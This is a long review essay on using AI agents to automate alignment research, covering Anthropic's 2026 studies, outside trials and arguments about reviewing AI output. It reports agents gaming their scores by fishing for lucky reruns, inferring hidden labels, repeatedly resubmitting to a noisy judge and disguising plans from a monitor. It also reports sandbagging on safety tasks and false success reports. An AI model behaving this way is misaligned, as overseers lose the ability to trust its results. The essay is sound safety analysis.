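Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI development suits this kind of learning because it has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He was answering Cindy Wu's objection that somebody must first define the measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into one that AI can pursue without gaming it. Patel replied that good measures of general AI progress already exist, and that real advances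 usually improve results on many of them at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from translation research but proved useful for far more.

Alignment researchers have good measures of how well some of their choices work. If the aim is to make a model deceive its users less often on a benchmark, an AI can try a training method and see the result within hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that giving AI researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results on measurable failures of this kind.

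Researchers get much less feedback on the choices that matter most. They have to decide which failures to expect from models more capable than today's, and which methods will still work on those models. They find out whether they were right only when such a model exists, and by then a mistake may be impossible to correct. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants AI companies to compete on a large benchmark of safety research, but accepts that people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving. Whether a technique will keep working on smarter models is one of the questions the post lists as hard to quantify.

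Developers could get some of this feedback from past models by having an AI choose among safety methods using only models from 2024, then checking its choices on models from 2026. That would test the right skill, but developers have only a few generations of models to learn from, and a failure that first appears in the next generation would not be in the data.

An AI could also learn research taste from expert opinion. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that a small model trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas captured their taste up to 27% better than leading models did. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. An AI trained this way would pick up the field's taste, including any mistakes the whole field makes.

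AI might still develop taste for problems with slow feedback if the taste it learns on problems with quick feedback carries over. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel he thought it unlikely that AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark but not at much else, because training on such tasks already improves models at other tasks.

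The evidence so far suggests that taste carries over only partly. Wen and colleagues' system was right 77% of the time on published ideas, but 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, one leading model's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for statistical significance. The models built their own tests, some of which predicted the hidden score poorly, and in alignment the researchers don't have such a score either.

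### Trying everything instead of choosing

A large enough workforce could manage without research taste if it had the resources to try everything. This works when each trial takes few resources and can be scored reliably, as in FunSearch's search for cap sets.

Variety can also help on larger tasks. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same AI agent often get stuck at different scores because each run keeps working on variations of its early ideas. He periodically splits the agent into several copies that keep its files but start new conversations, and after a while continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method scored 66% better than a single run and 44% better than the best of several separate runs, with the same computing power.

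Research taste matters most for experiments that researchers can't do on a small scale, because a large lab has enough computing power to run hundreds of small trials instead of choosing among them. At 3,000 chip-hours per trial, the budget in InnovationEval, 200 trials would take 600,000 chip-hours. With 5% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that would take about seven hours, ignoring the time each trial needs to run. But if a method has to be tested on a very large model, a trial might need 20,000 chips for a month. The same share of computing power could then run only four trials at a time, so 200 trials would take more than four years, while 20 would take five months.

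The workforce also has to think of the right direction before trying it. Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, but the share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose only slowly before levelling off. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier papers that had probably inspired 11,683 published ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Evans found that no model proposed a null hypothesis (a claim that something has no effect) without being asked to. An alignment workforce with the same tendency might never suggest that a popular safety method has no effect.

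A wrong measure of success is more dangerous than a shortage of chips, because adding trials makes the problem worse. Suppose one direction in 1,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the measure, while the best honest direction scores 80%. Trying ten directions gives a team a 1% chance of finding an exploit, and trying 1,000 raises that chance to 63%. If the team finds one and picks the highest score, it will choose the exploit over the direction that works.

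Something similar happened in InnovationEval. When their methods brought little or no improvement, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye caught this by checking the two submissions by hand, but a workforce of 100,000 would produce far more to check.

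## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of Claude agents did alignment research largely on their own. In both, the agents worked on tasks whose outcomes could be graded, so they could try an idea and see its score instead of relying on research taste.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, took up a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. Co-author Jan Leike used to lead that team. To imitate people supervising an AI more capable than they are, a weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the AI. The strong model learns from the weak model's labels, many of which are wrong. The aim is for it to perform as well as if all the labels had been right.

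The weak model in the April study had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the strong one had four billion. On the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*M* − *W*) ÷ (*S* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *M* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. For example, if *W* is 60% and *S* is 80%, a method that gives an *M* of 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

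Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Then they started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The agents did not have the correct labels, but could send their predictions to a server and get a PGR back as often as they liked. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

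One of their methods, called Overlap Density, ranks the training examples and trains the strong model on only the top half. The strong model represents each example as a list of numbers, with similar lists for examples it treats as similar. If an example's label differs from those of its nearest neighbours, the weak model probably got it wrong. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how well each label matches its neighbours' labels, with some preference for examples that have many close neighbours and labels the weak model was fairly sure of, but not certain. This gave a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien", but they could understand it, and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

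The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could check their score without limit, which let them tune their methods to the test.

Results on new data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the best method was applied to two other tasks, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code result was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

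The researchers also tried one method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This test provides no evidence that the approach works on large models, but it is only weak evidence that the approach fails on them, because the researchers tested only one method and suspect that they read out the model's preferences too crudely.

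### Agents that had the same ideas

The researchers assigned each of the nine agents a different starting direction. One was to try tools for looking inside models, for example, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine, which had no assigned directions, soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team made slower progress and ended with a score a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

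The researchers deliberately kept the assignments vague. The agents did much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Imposing a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to experiment also hurt performance, because agents free to choose their own steps ran a small test first and committed to full training only if it worked. These lessons come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

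So each agent's research direction mattered, at least on this problem, and a person could set it in a sentence or two. But each condition had only one team, so some of the difference may be luck.

### Agents that gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some noticed patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Others repeated the same training with different random settings and kept the highest score, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the set-up, the agents found other ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

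Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But some shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions that the researchers had set aside to catch them, presumably because those questions shared the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on a new dataset.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave agents the more practical job of mitigating ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. These agents could choose their own training methods, whereas a similar agent that Anthropic had published in March worked within a fixed pipeline (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026, *A3*).

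For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, then choose a method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
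4. Train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring and post the result.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it closed 80% of the gap on two others. This matters because methods that agents optimised for a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

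Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the agents | Human ideas | Hours until agents passed the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
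| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None | |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims a source doesn't support) | 40% | None | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

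The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). Their methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvement held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When an AI auditor made up new conversations to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

### Why the human comparison is uneven

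The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The researchers never saw a score and could not fix anything, though few would expect their first version of a method to be their best. The agents, by contrast, saw a score after every attempt.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and some of those will have scored well by luck. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap and random noise typically shifts a score by five points. The best of 150 would then appear to close about 63%, while the best of four would appear to close about 55%. The held-out benchmark shows that the agents' improvements were real, but not how far ahead of the human ideas they were.

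The agents' lead also depends on which human idea they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents' average of 85% over several runs with an average of 20% for six human ideas. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

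The agents' advantage looks smaller when measured in labour, though their work was still cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 agent-hours, not counting the literature survey. The people put in at most 240 hours over seven failures, or about 34 hours per failure. So the agents matched the people after about the same amount of work. At Chen and colleagues' rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, the agents' work cost about $130 and the people's about $5,100, although the agents also needed chips for their experiments.

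With 200 test questions, the capability check could reliably detect only drops of more than 11 to 13 points in how well a model follows instructions. All ten reported methods reduced that ability, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss in a product without knowing its true size.

The title of the version that Anthropic released on 28 August said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. In a later version, Chen and colleagues dropped that word from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The revised abstract also calls the human methods "one-shot" and says that the agents' methods "largely" preserve the model's abilities. The revised wording fits the evidence better.

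### Whether assigned directions help

Agents with assigned research directions did much better in April, but in August directions from people made no difference. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups scored similarly. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, and agents that explored more widely did not score higher.

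The agents in August converged on similar methods at least as strongly as those in April. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a published paper. On power seeking, 95% of their methods came from one family. But on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched to another kind of training when it scored better.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that variety helped more on the weak-teacher problem than on the August failures. For most of the August failures, researchers had already published a technique that works, and the agents gained by refining it. The weak-teacher problem had no such technique, since the best human-tuned method recovered less than a quarter of the gap. If this explanation is right, humans should assign directions to the agents when nobody knows a good approach, but doing so matters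 less otherwise. However, the August study also used a newer model and gave every team a literature survey, either of which could have made human directions unnecessary. Its comparison of 60 runs is much stronger evidence than the April study's comparison of two teams, but only for failures of the kind it tested.

In a small follow-up on variety, two extra agents could test a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The judge rated their best methods more novel than the human ideas, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the auditor's conversations, however, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

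### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Leike proposed that each generation of AI align the next, which means the researcher will often be weaker than the model it works on. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on all ten failures together. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

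This result is better than the April trial on a large model, and it eases some of the doubt that such methods work at full size. But Sonnet had tuned its data against the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, whereas the difficult case is a successor far more capable than its supervisor. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

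The researchers caught less cheating by the August agents than by the April agents. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), in most cases because the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to hide its cheating could evade it.

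### Trials and benchmarks by others

People outside Anthropic have had more mixed results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three trials at Arcadia Impact, each with four to six Claude agents. In the most successful one, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The official score was useless because the first attempts already reached the maximum. The agents then designed harder tests and found a method that worked.

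That is encouraging, because it suggests that agents can sometimes set themselves a better measure than people gave them. In another trial, however, agents exploited a flaw in the measure they were given. They had to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge graded. They soon noticed that the judge gave the same text different grades, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers told them to try something new, they made a slightly larger edit and then went back to resubmitting. The task had prescribed the post's conclusion, which may have encouraged the agents to treat the task as a game.

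Arcadia repeated both trials and got much the same behaviour, although it used a different Claude model when repeating the second. Two runs of the blog-post task came up with the same odd piece of evidence, the share of a software project's code that Claude had written. Repeating a run therefore adds less than the coverage formula predicts for independent attempts.

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol a 12-billion-parameter Google model whose safety training had been removed. Another AI model graded each answer three times. After 12 hours, on questions Sol had not used for tuning, verdicts that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to one. The official version of the model received 26 such verdicts. But verdicts that the model had refused a harmless request rose from none to 25 out of 348, or about 7%, exceeding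 the five-point limit Skye and Eam had set beforehand. This is a small version of the August pattern, in which the targeted behaviour improves a lot and something else gets worse.

Some benchmarks now test single research skills. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find which of a model's 131,072 internal features stands for a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best of ten agents scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agents' features responded to the right texts almost as well as the experts' did (92.9 vs. 98.9), but strengthening those features was far less effective at changing the model's output (31.5 vs. 57.8). The agents often designed sensible experiments and then misread the measurements.

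Anthropic found a related weakness in agents investigating AuditBench, a set of 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that produced accurate evidence about a model often didn't help the agent, because the agent underused them or drew the wrong conclusion.

AISafetyResearchBench was still only a proposal in late November 2026. It would be a large benchmark of safety research that frmsaul wants companies to compete on, partly meant to detect models that deliberately underperform. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. If that is common, an agent's failure at alignment research may not show that it can't do the task, and anyone relying on thousands of copies of an agent would have to check that they are trying.

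### What more agents or faster ones would have added

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This would be difficult in their experiment. Its 800 hours, split among 1,000 agents, would give each agent 48 minutes, but a single training run could take up to two hours. An agent with a run that long would have to stop before seeing its first result. More agents could try more ideas at once, but the ideas that did well in April came from many rounds of trial and error.

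Neither study varied the number of agents while keeping the total hours the same, so neither measures what an extra agent adds. The closest comparison is a run on sycophancy in which the five agents could not read each other's results. They closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when they could. This suggests that the agents built on each other's work, but each condition ran only once.

Faster thinking would have helped more, but training time would have limited the gain. With about 150 methods split among five agents, each agent had 30 to train, which takes 15 hours at half an hour per method. If a team used its full 48 hours, infinitely fast thinking would have made it at most 3.2 times faster, and less once scoring time is included.

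The evidence on insight is weaker. Overlap Density and the 0.97 result show that agents can find methods people had not tried, on a problem where published methods did badly. They don't show that people could not have found these methods, because no human team had 800 hours and unlimited access to the score. A fair test would give a human team the same hours, chips and feedback, then compare the humans and agents on a dataset neither had seen.

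In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. The April agents did experiments, and the August agents mostly did direct work. People did nearly all the conceptual work in both studies by choosing the problem, defining success and building the test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about research for which there is no such test, and both studies avoided that kind of research.

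Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too rare in weaker models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict them, using failures from earlier generations of models as examples. Other failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so each fix would take days to test. If a test took three days instead of half an hour and five tests could run at once, trying 150 methods would take three months.

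## Research output that nobody can check

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents could submit a result and get a score, but much alignment research can't be scored this way. If 100,000 AI researchers argue that some training method will still work on a model far more capable than any that exists, somebody has to read the argument and decide whether to believe it. Critics object that a fast workforce will produce many more answers than people can check. The extra research might then not make AI any safer.

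### Whether checking is easier than finding

Plans for automated alignment research usually assume, as Jan Leike does, that judging research is easier than doing it. Many problems are easier to check than to solve. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not fully check the AI output that would matter most. In his view, a very capable AI is useful because it works out things people don't know, and without that knowledge people can't foresee everything its proposal would do. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied within weeks that this claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued from practical experience of research and development that checking a result is much easier than finding it in almost every field.

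John Wentworth objected later that year that this rule holds only for a selected set of problems. People who believe it tend to think of puzzles and passwords, which are easy to check by definition. His counterexample was the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such programs are easy to write, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

A client can avoid the problem in this example by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Reviewers only need to recognise one good answer, not judge every possible one. People could likewise tell AI researchers to submit only work that a human expert can follow. That rule would sacrifice little if some workable solution to alignment is simple enough, but it would exclude every workable solution if none is. Christiano described the dilemma in an earlier interview with the careers organisation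 80,000 Hours. If an AI defends its design for a particle accelerator with physics that nobody understands, people can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things AI could do. Seeing what happens is a reasonable test for an accelerator, but it may not be for a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky has also argued that training makes the problem worse. If people reward an AI for alignment proposals that convince them, and they can't reliably tell good proposals from bad ones, a more capable AI will mainly get better at convincing them. Wentworth thinks something like this is the most likely way for the plan to fail. In a January 2025 essay, he predicted that the first AI systems able to do alignment research would produce "slop", meaning plausible work that doesn't solve the problem. He expected people to rely on this work to build stronger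 AI, so the plan could fail even if the first systems intended no harm.

Carlsmith points out that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which would be odd if judging it were easy. This gives Yudkowsky and Wentworth some support. But part of that disagreement is about which directions look promising, and people can find that hard to judge even when they agree on whether a finished result is correct.

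By November 2026 Christiano was worried about the people doing the checking. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and said that risk assessment is probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI development is accelerating. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2022, because checking a solution can be far easier than finding one and still be too hard for people who have only a few months to do it.

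Other researchers remain just as divided. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent one of the main methods for checking AI work. Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

### Carlsmith's ordering of research

Christiano's rule may hold for some alignment research and fail for the rest. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

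The easiest research to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. What he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, is harder to evaluate. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are less clear-cut than a score, but scientists have a good record of settling them, because new experiments and proofs keep ruling out wrong answers. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can only think and argue their way to a view. His standard examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where experts often continue to disagree.

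Some alignment research involves raising a score, as when researchers train a model to flatter its users less. Some is normal science, such as the finding that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in other ways. Some is conceptual, such as deciding what dangers a model smarter than people would pose, or whether a large collection of test results justifies releasing it.

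Carlsmith expects experimental work to be easier for developers to automate than conceptual work, and proposes using automated experiments to find ways of checking conceptual work. An AI workforce could run a huge number of these experiments. In one of his examples, developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, then try to reach the same results with the model's help. If they succeed with one way of supervising the model and fail with another, developers learn which to prefer.

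Such tests are harder to build for conceptual work because there is rarely an agreed answer. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether a method helps people find them. Developers could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Or they could ask it to predict what will happen in a simulated civilisation, and then run the simulation to check.

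These experiments would be well worth doing, but a method that helps people find planted mistakes may still miss mistakes that nobody knows how to plant. Somebody would still have to judge how far the results apply to questions about superintelligence, which is itself a conceptual question.

People also judge work by who produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who hears a long, consistent alibi from a suspect. The story counts in the suspect's favour because most people could not invent one so detailed. A superintelligence could, so the same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager can check a programmer's code less thoroughly if she knows that any bugs are honest mistakes. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would therefore help people judge its research, even where they can't fully follow it.

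Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that AI companies need to solve much of this problem anyway. They want to sell AI that can plan a business strategy or look for new cancer treatments, and both take judgement to evaluate. But he warns that their solutions may come too late, and that mistakes are more serious in alignment, where there may be no second chance.

He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI researcher mostly through experiments, then have it do much of the conceptual work. But before giving it that work, they would have to combine the experimental results into an overall judgement that it is safe.

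### Errors that get past reviewers

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Irving, at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examine that overall judgement in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a series of models, each of which helps people study the next. Before releasing a model, its developers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not secretly pursuing its own goals (scheming). Mistakes can build up along the series. If each assessment has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will be badly wrong.

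An AI that was already scheming could sabotage the research. Or nobody may find a way to align the next model, but then people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which nobody sabotages anything and the research looks convincing, but the assessment is wrong.

They blame what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at once, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Asking more people then doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

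Deciding what a measurement implies is one research task that is hard to supervise. Developers can't safely test whether a model would abuse real power by giving it some, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the model they care about. Combining many uncertain results into one probability and deciding which lines of research deserve more resources are also hard to supervise.

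Whole fields have made mistakes of this kind. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The error did little harm in the decades before later work corrected it. In alignment, by contrast, people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous model.

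Developers find many problems in weaker models, while the problems are still easy to fix, and most errors may show up there first. But developers can't find a flaw this way if it makes no difference until a model is capable enough to exploit it.

Human researchers also make errors that nobody detects, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. In an invented example, a model's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. Training then teaches the model to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, which leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones in its next papers. At the same catch rates, reviewers find 9 errors and miss 17. The work has improved, but the errors found have fallen by almost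 90% and the errors missed by only about a third, so anyone who judged the model by the errors they found would trust it too much.

AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Suppose an agent is testing whether another model is scheming. It might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would let the model know it is being tested, but a careful reviewer could catch that. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model could detect the test from details a reviewer would never check.

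Reviewers who must check a lot of work quickly are more likely to miss things. Some solutions may also depend on concepts that people cannot understand. Agents may invent their own measures of alignment, as human researchers do now, and a hidden flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve the score.

The evidence that AI errors are harder to spot is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that models sometimes present failed work as finished. Testers could count these cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how many errors people miss in ordinary research.

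### Ten studies that share an assumption

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in that theory could undermine them all.

Suppose a safe model passes every study and an unsafe one passes any given study with probability 1/3. One pass then triples the odds that a model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply those odds by 3^10, or about 59,000.

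Now add a 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong, in which case an unsafe model would pass all ten studies anyway. The probability that an unsafe model passes everything becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10 ≈ 0.10002

A safe model is still certain to pass, so ten passes favour "safe" by only about ten to one. Someone who initially thought "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 59,000 in the first calculation.

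| Studies passed | Odds for "safe" if independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw | With a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 | 71 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the first five studies provide nearly all the evidence, and a thousand more of the same kind would add almost nothing. Testing the assumption itself would help far more. If that reduced the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1%, the odds would rise to 100 to one. A second set of ten studies would have the same effect if it relied on a different, independent assumption with its own 10% chance of being wrong. A large AI workforce could do either, but only if someone notices the assumption.

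None of the ten studies measures the 10% either. A reviewer who estimates the figure at 1% will overstate the odds tenfold, even if every study is flawless. Copies of one model share blind spots, which makes the figure harder to estimate, and human reviewers share biases too.

Studies that share an assumption can also all fail suddenly. Researchers may have good reason to assume that today's models cannot influence their own training to protect their goals, an ability called gradient hacking. If the next model can, every study that relied on that assumption fails.

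Safety engineers in other fields handle evidence of this kind with methods such as the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain claims depend on which others and attaches probabilities to the links. It would stop people from counting a known assumption ten times, but it can't include a link nobody has thought of.

### Debate and other help for reviewers

Researchers are developing scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy. Someone who doesn't understand the science behind it can't give the AI feedback that would make the report more accurate.

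In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The hope is that a false argument has a weak step and the opponent will point it out, so the judge has to examine only that step.

Debate has worked well on some simple tasks. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that had the text, compared with 60% without any help. But the answers were in the text, and the models could quote passages, which a program checked against it. A judge of conceptual research seldom has such reliable evidence.

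A newer test on actual research was less encouraging. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark built from existing AI safety papers, in which a judge must tell a real codebase from one with a subtle, deliberate flaw. People do badly at this. Debate helped an AI judge little or not at all. Having many agents each look for one kind of flaw worked slightly better than a single judge, though the difference could be due to chance. If further tests confirm the improvement, this method would suit a large workforce, because agents can look for different flaws at the same time.

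Debate may also be limited in principle. Carlsmith thinks a large team of crowd workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could divide it into small parts and listen to AI systems debate each one. Human experts might have the same trouble with research far beyond their own level. He is more hopeful about research at the level of top human experts, which is all the plan needs at first.

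Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the next real one. Dividing up the work is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Debate works best when an argument is a chain of logical steps, because one faulty step is then enough to defeat the argument. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method does that well.

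### Training on tasks that people can check

Another approach is to train models on tasks with known answers, which Bowkis and colleagues call training proxies, and hope that the skill carries over to similar tasks whose answers are unknown. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would get better at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. The two tasks have a lot in common, but if the existing tests fail to detect some kind of dishonesty, the model could predict every result correctly and still learn nothing about it.

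Some people expect that training models on more and more checkable tasks will give them generally good judgement. They point out that models already write well, although no program can score good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so human feedback could teach models to produce it. They expect less progress where people's own judgement is unreliable.

Developers can at least measure how well a skill carries over between tasks they can grade. Carlsmith suggests sorting physics problems into levels of difficulty, training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If the model does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3, which nobody can grade. The evidence gets weaker as the gap in difficulty grows, and it holds only if the model isn't deliberately behaving differently on tasks people can check.

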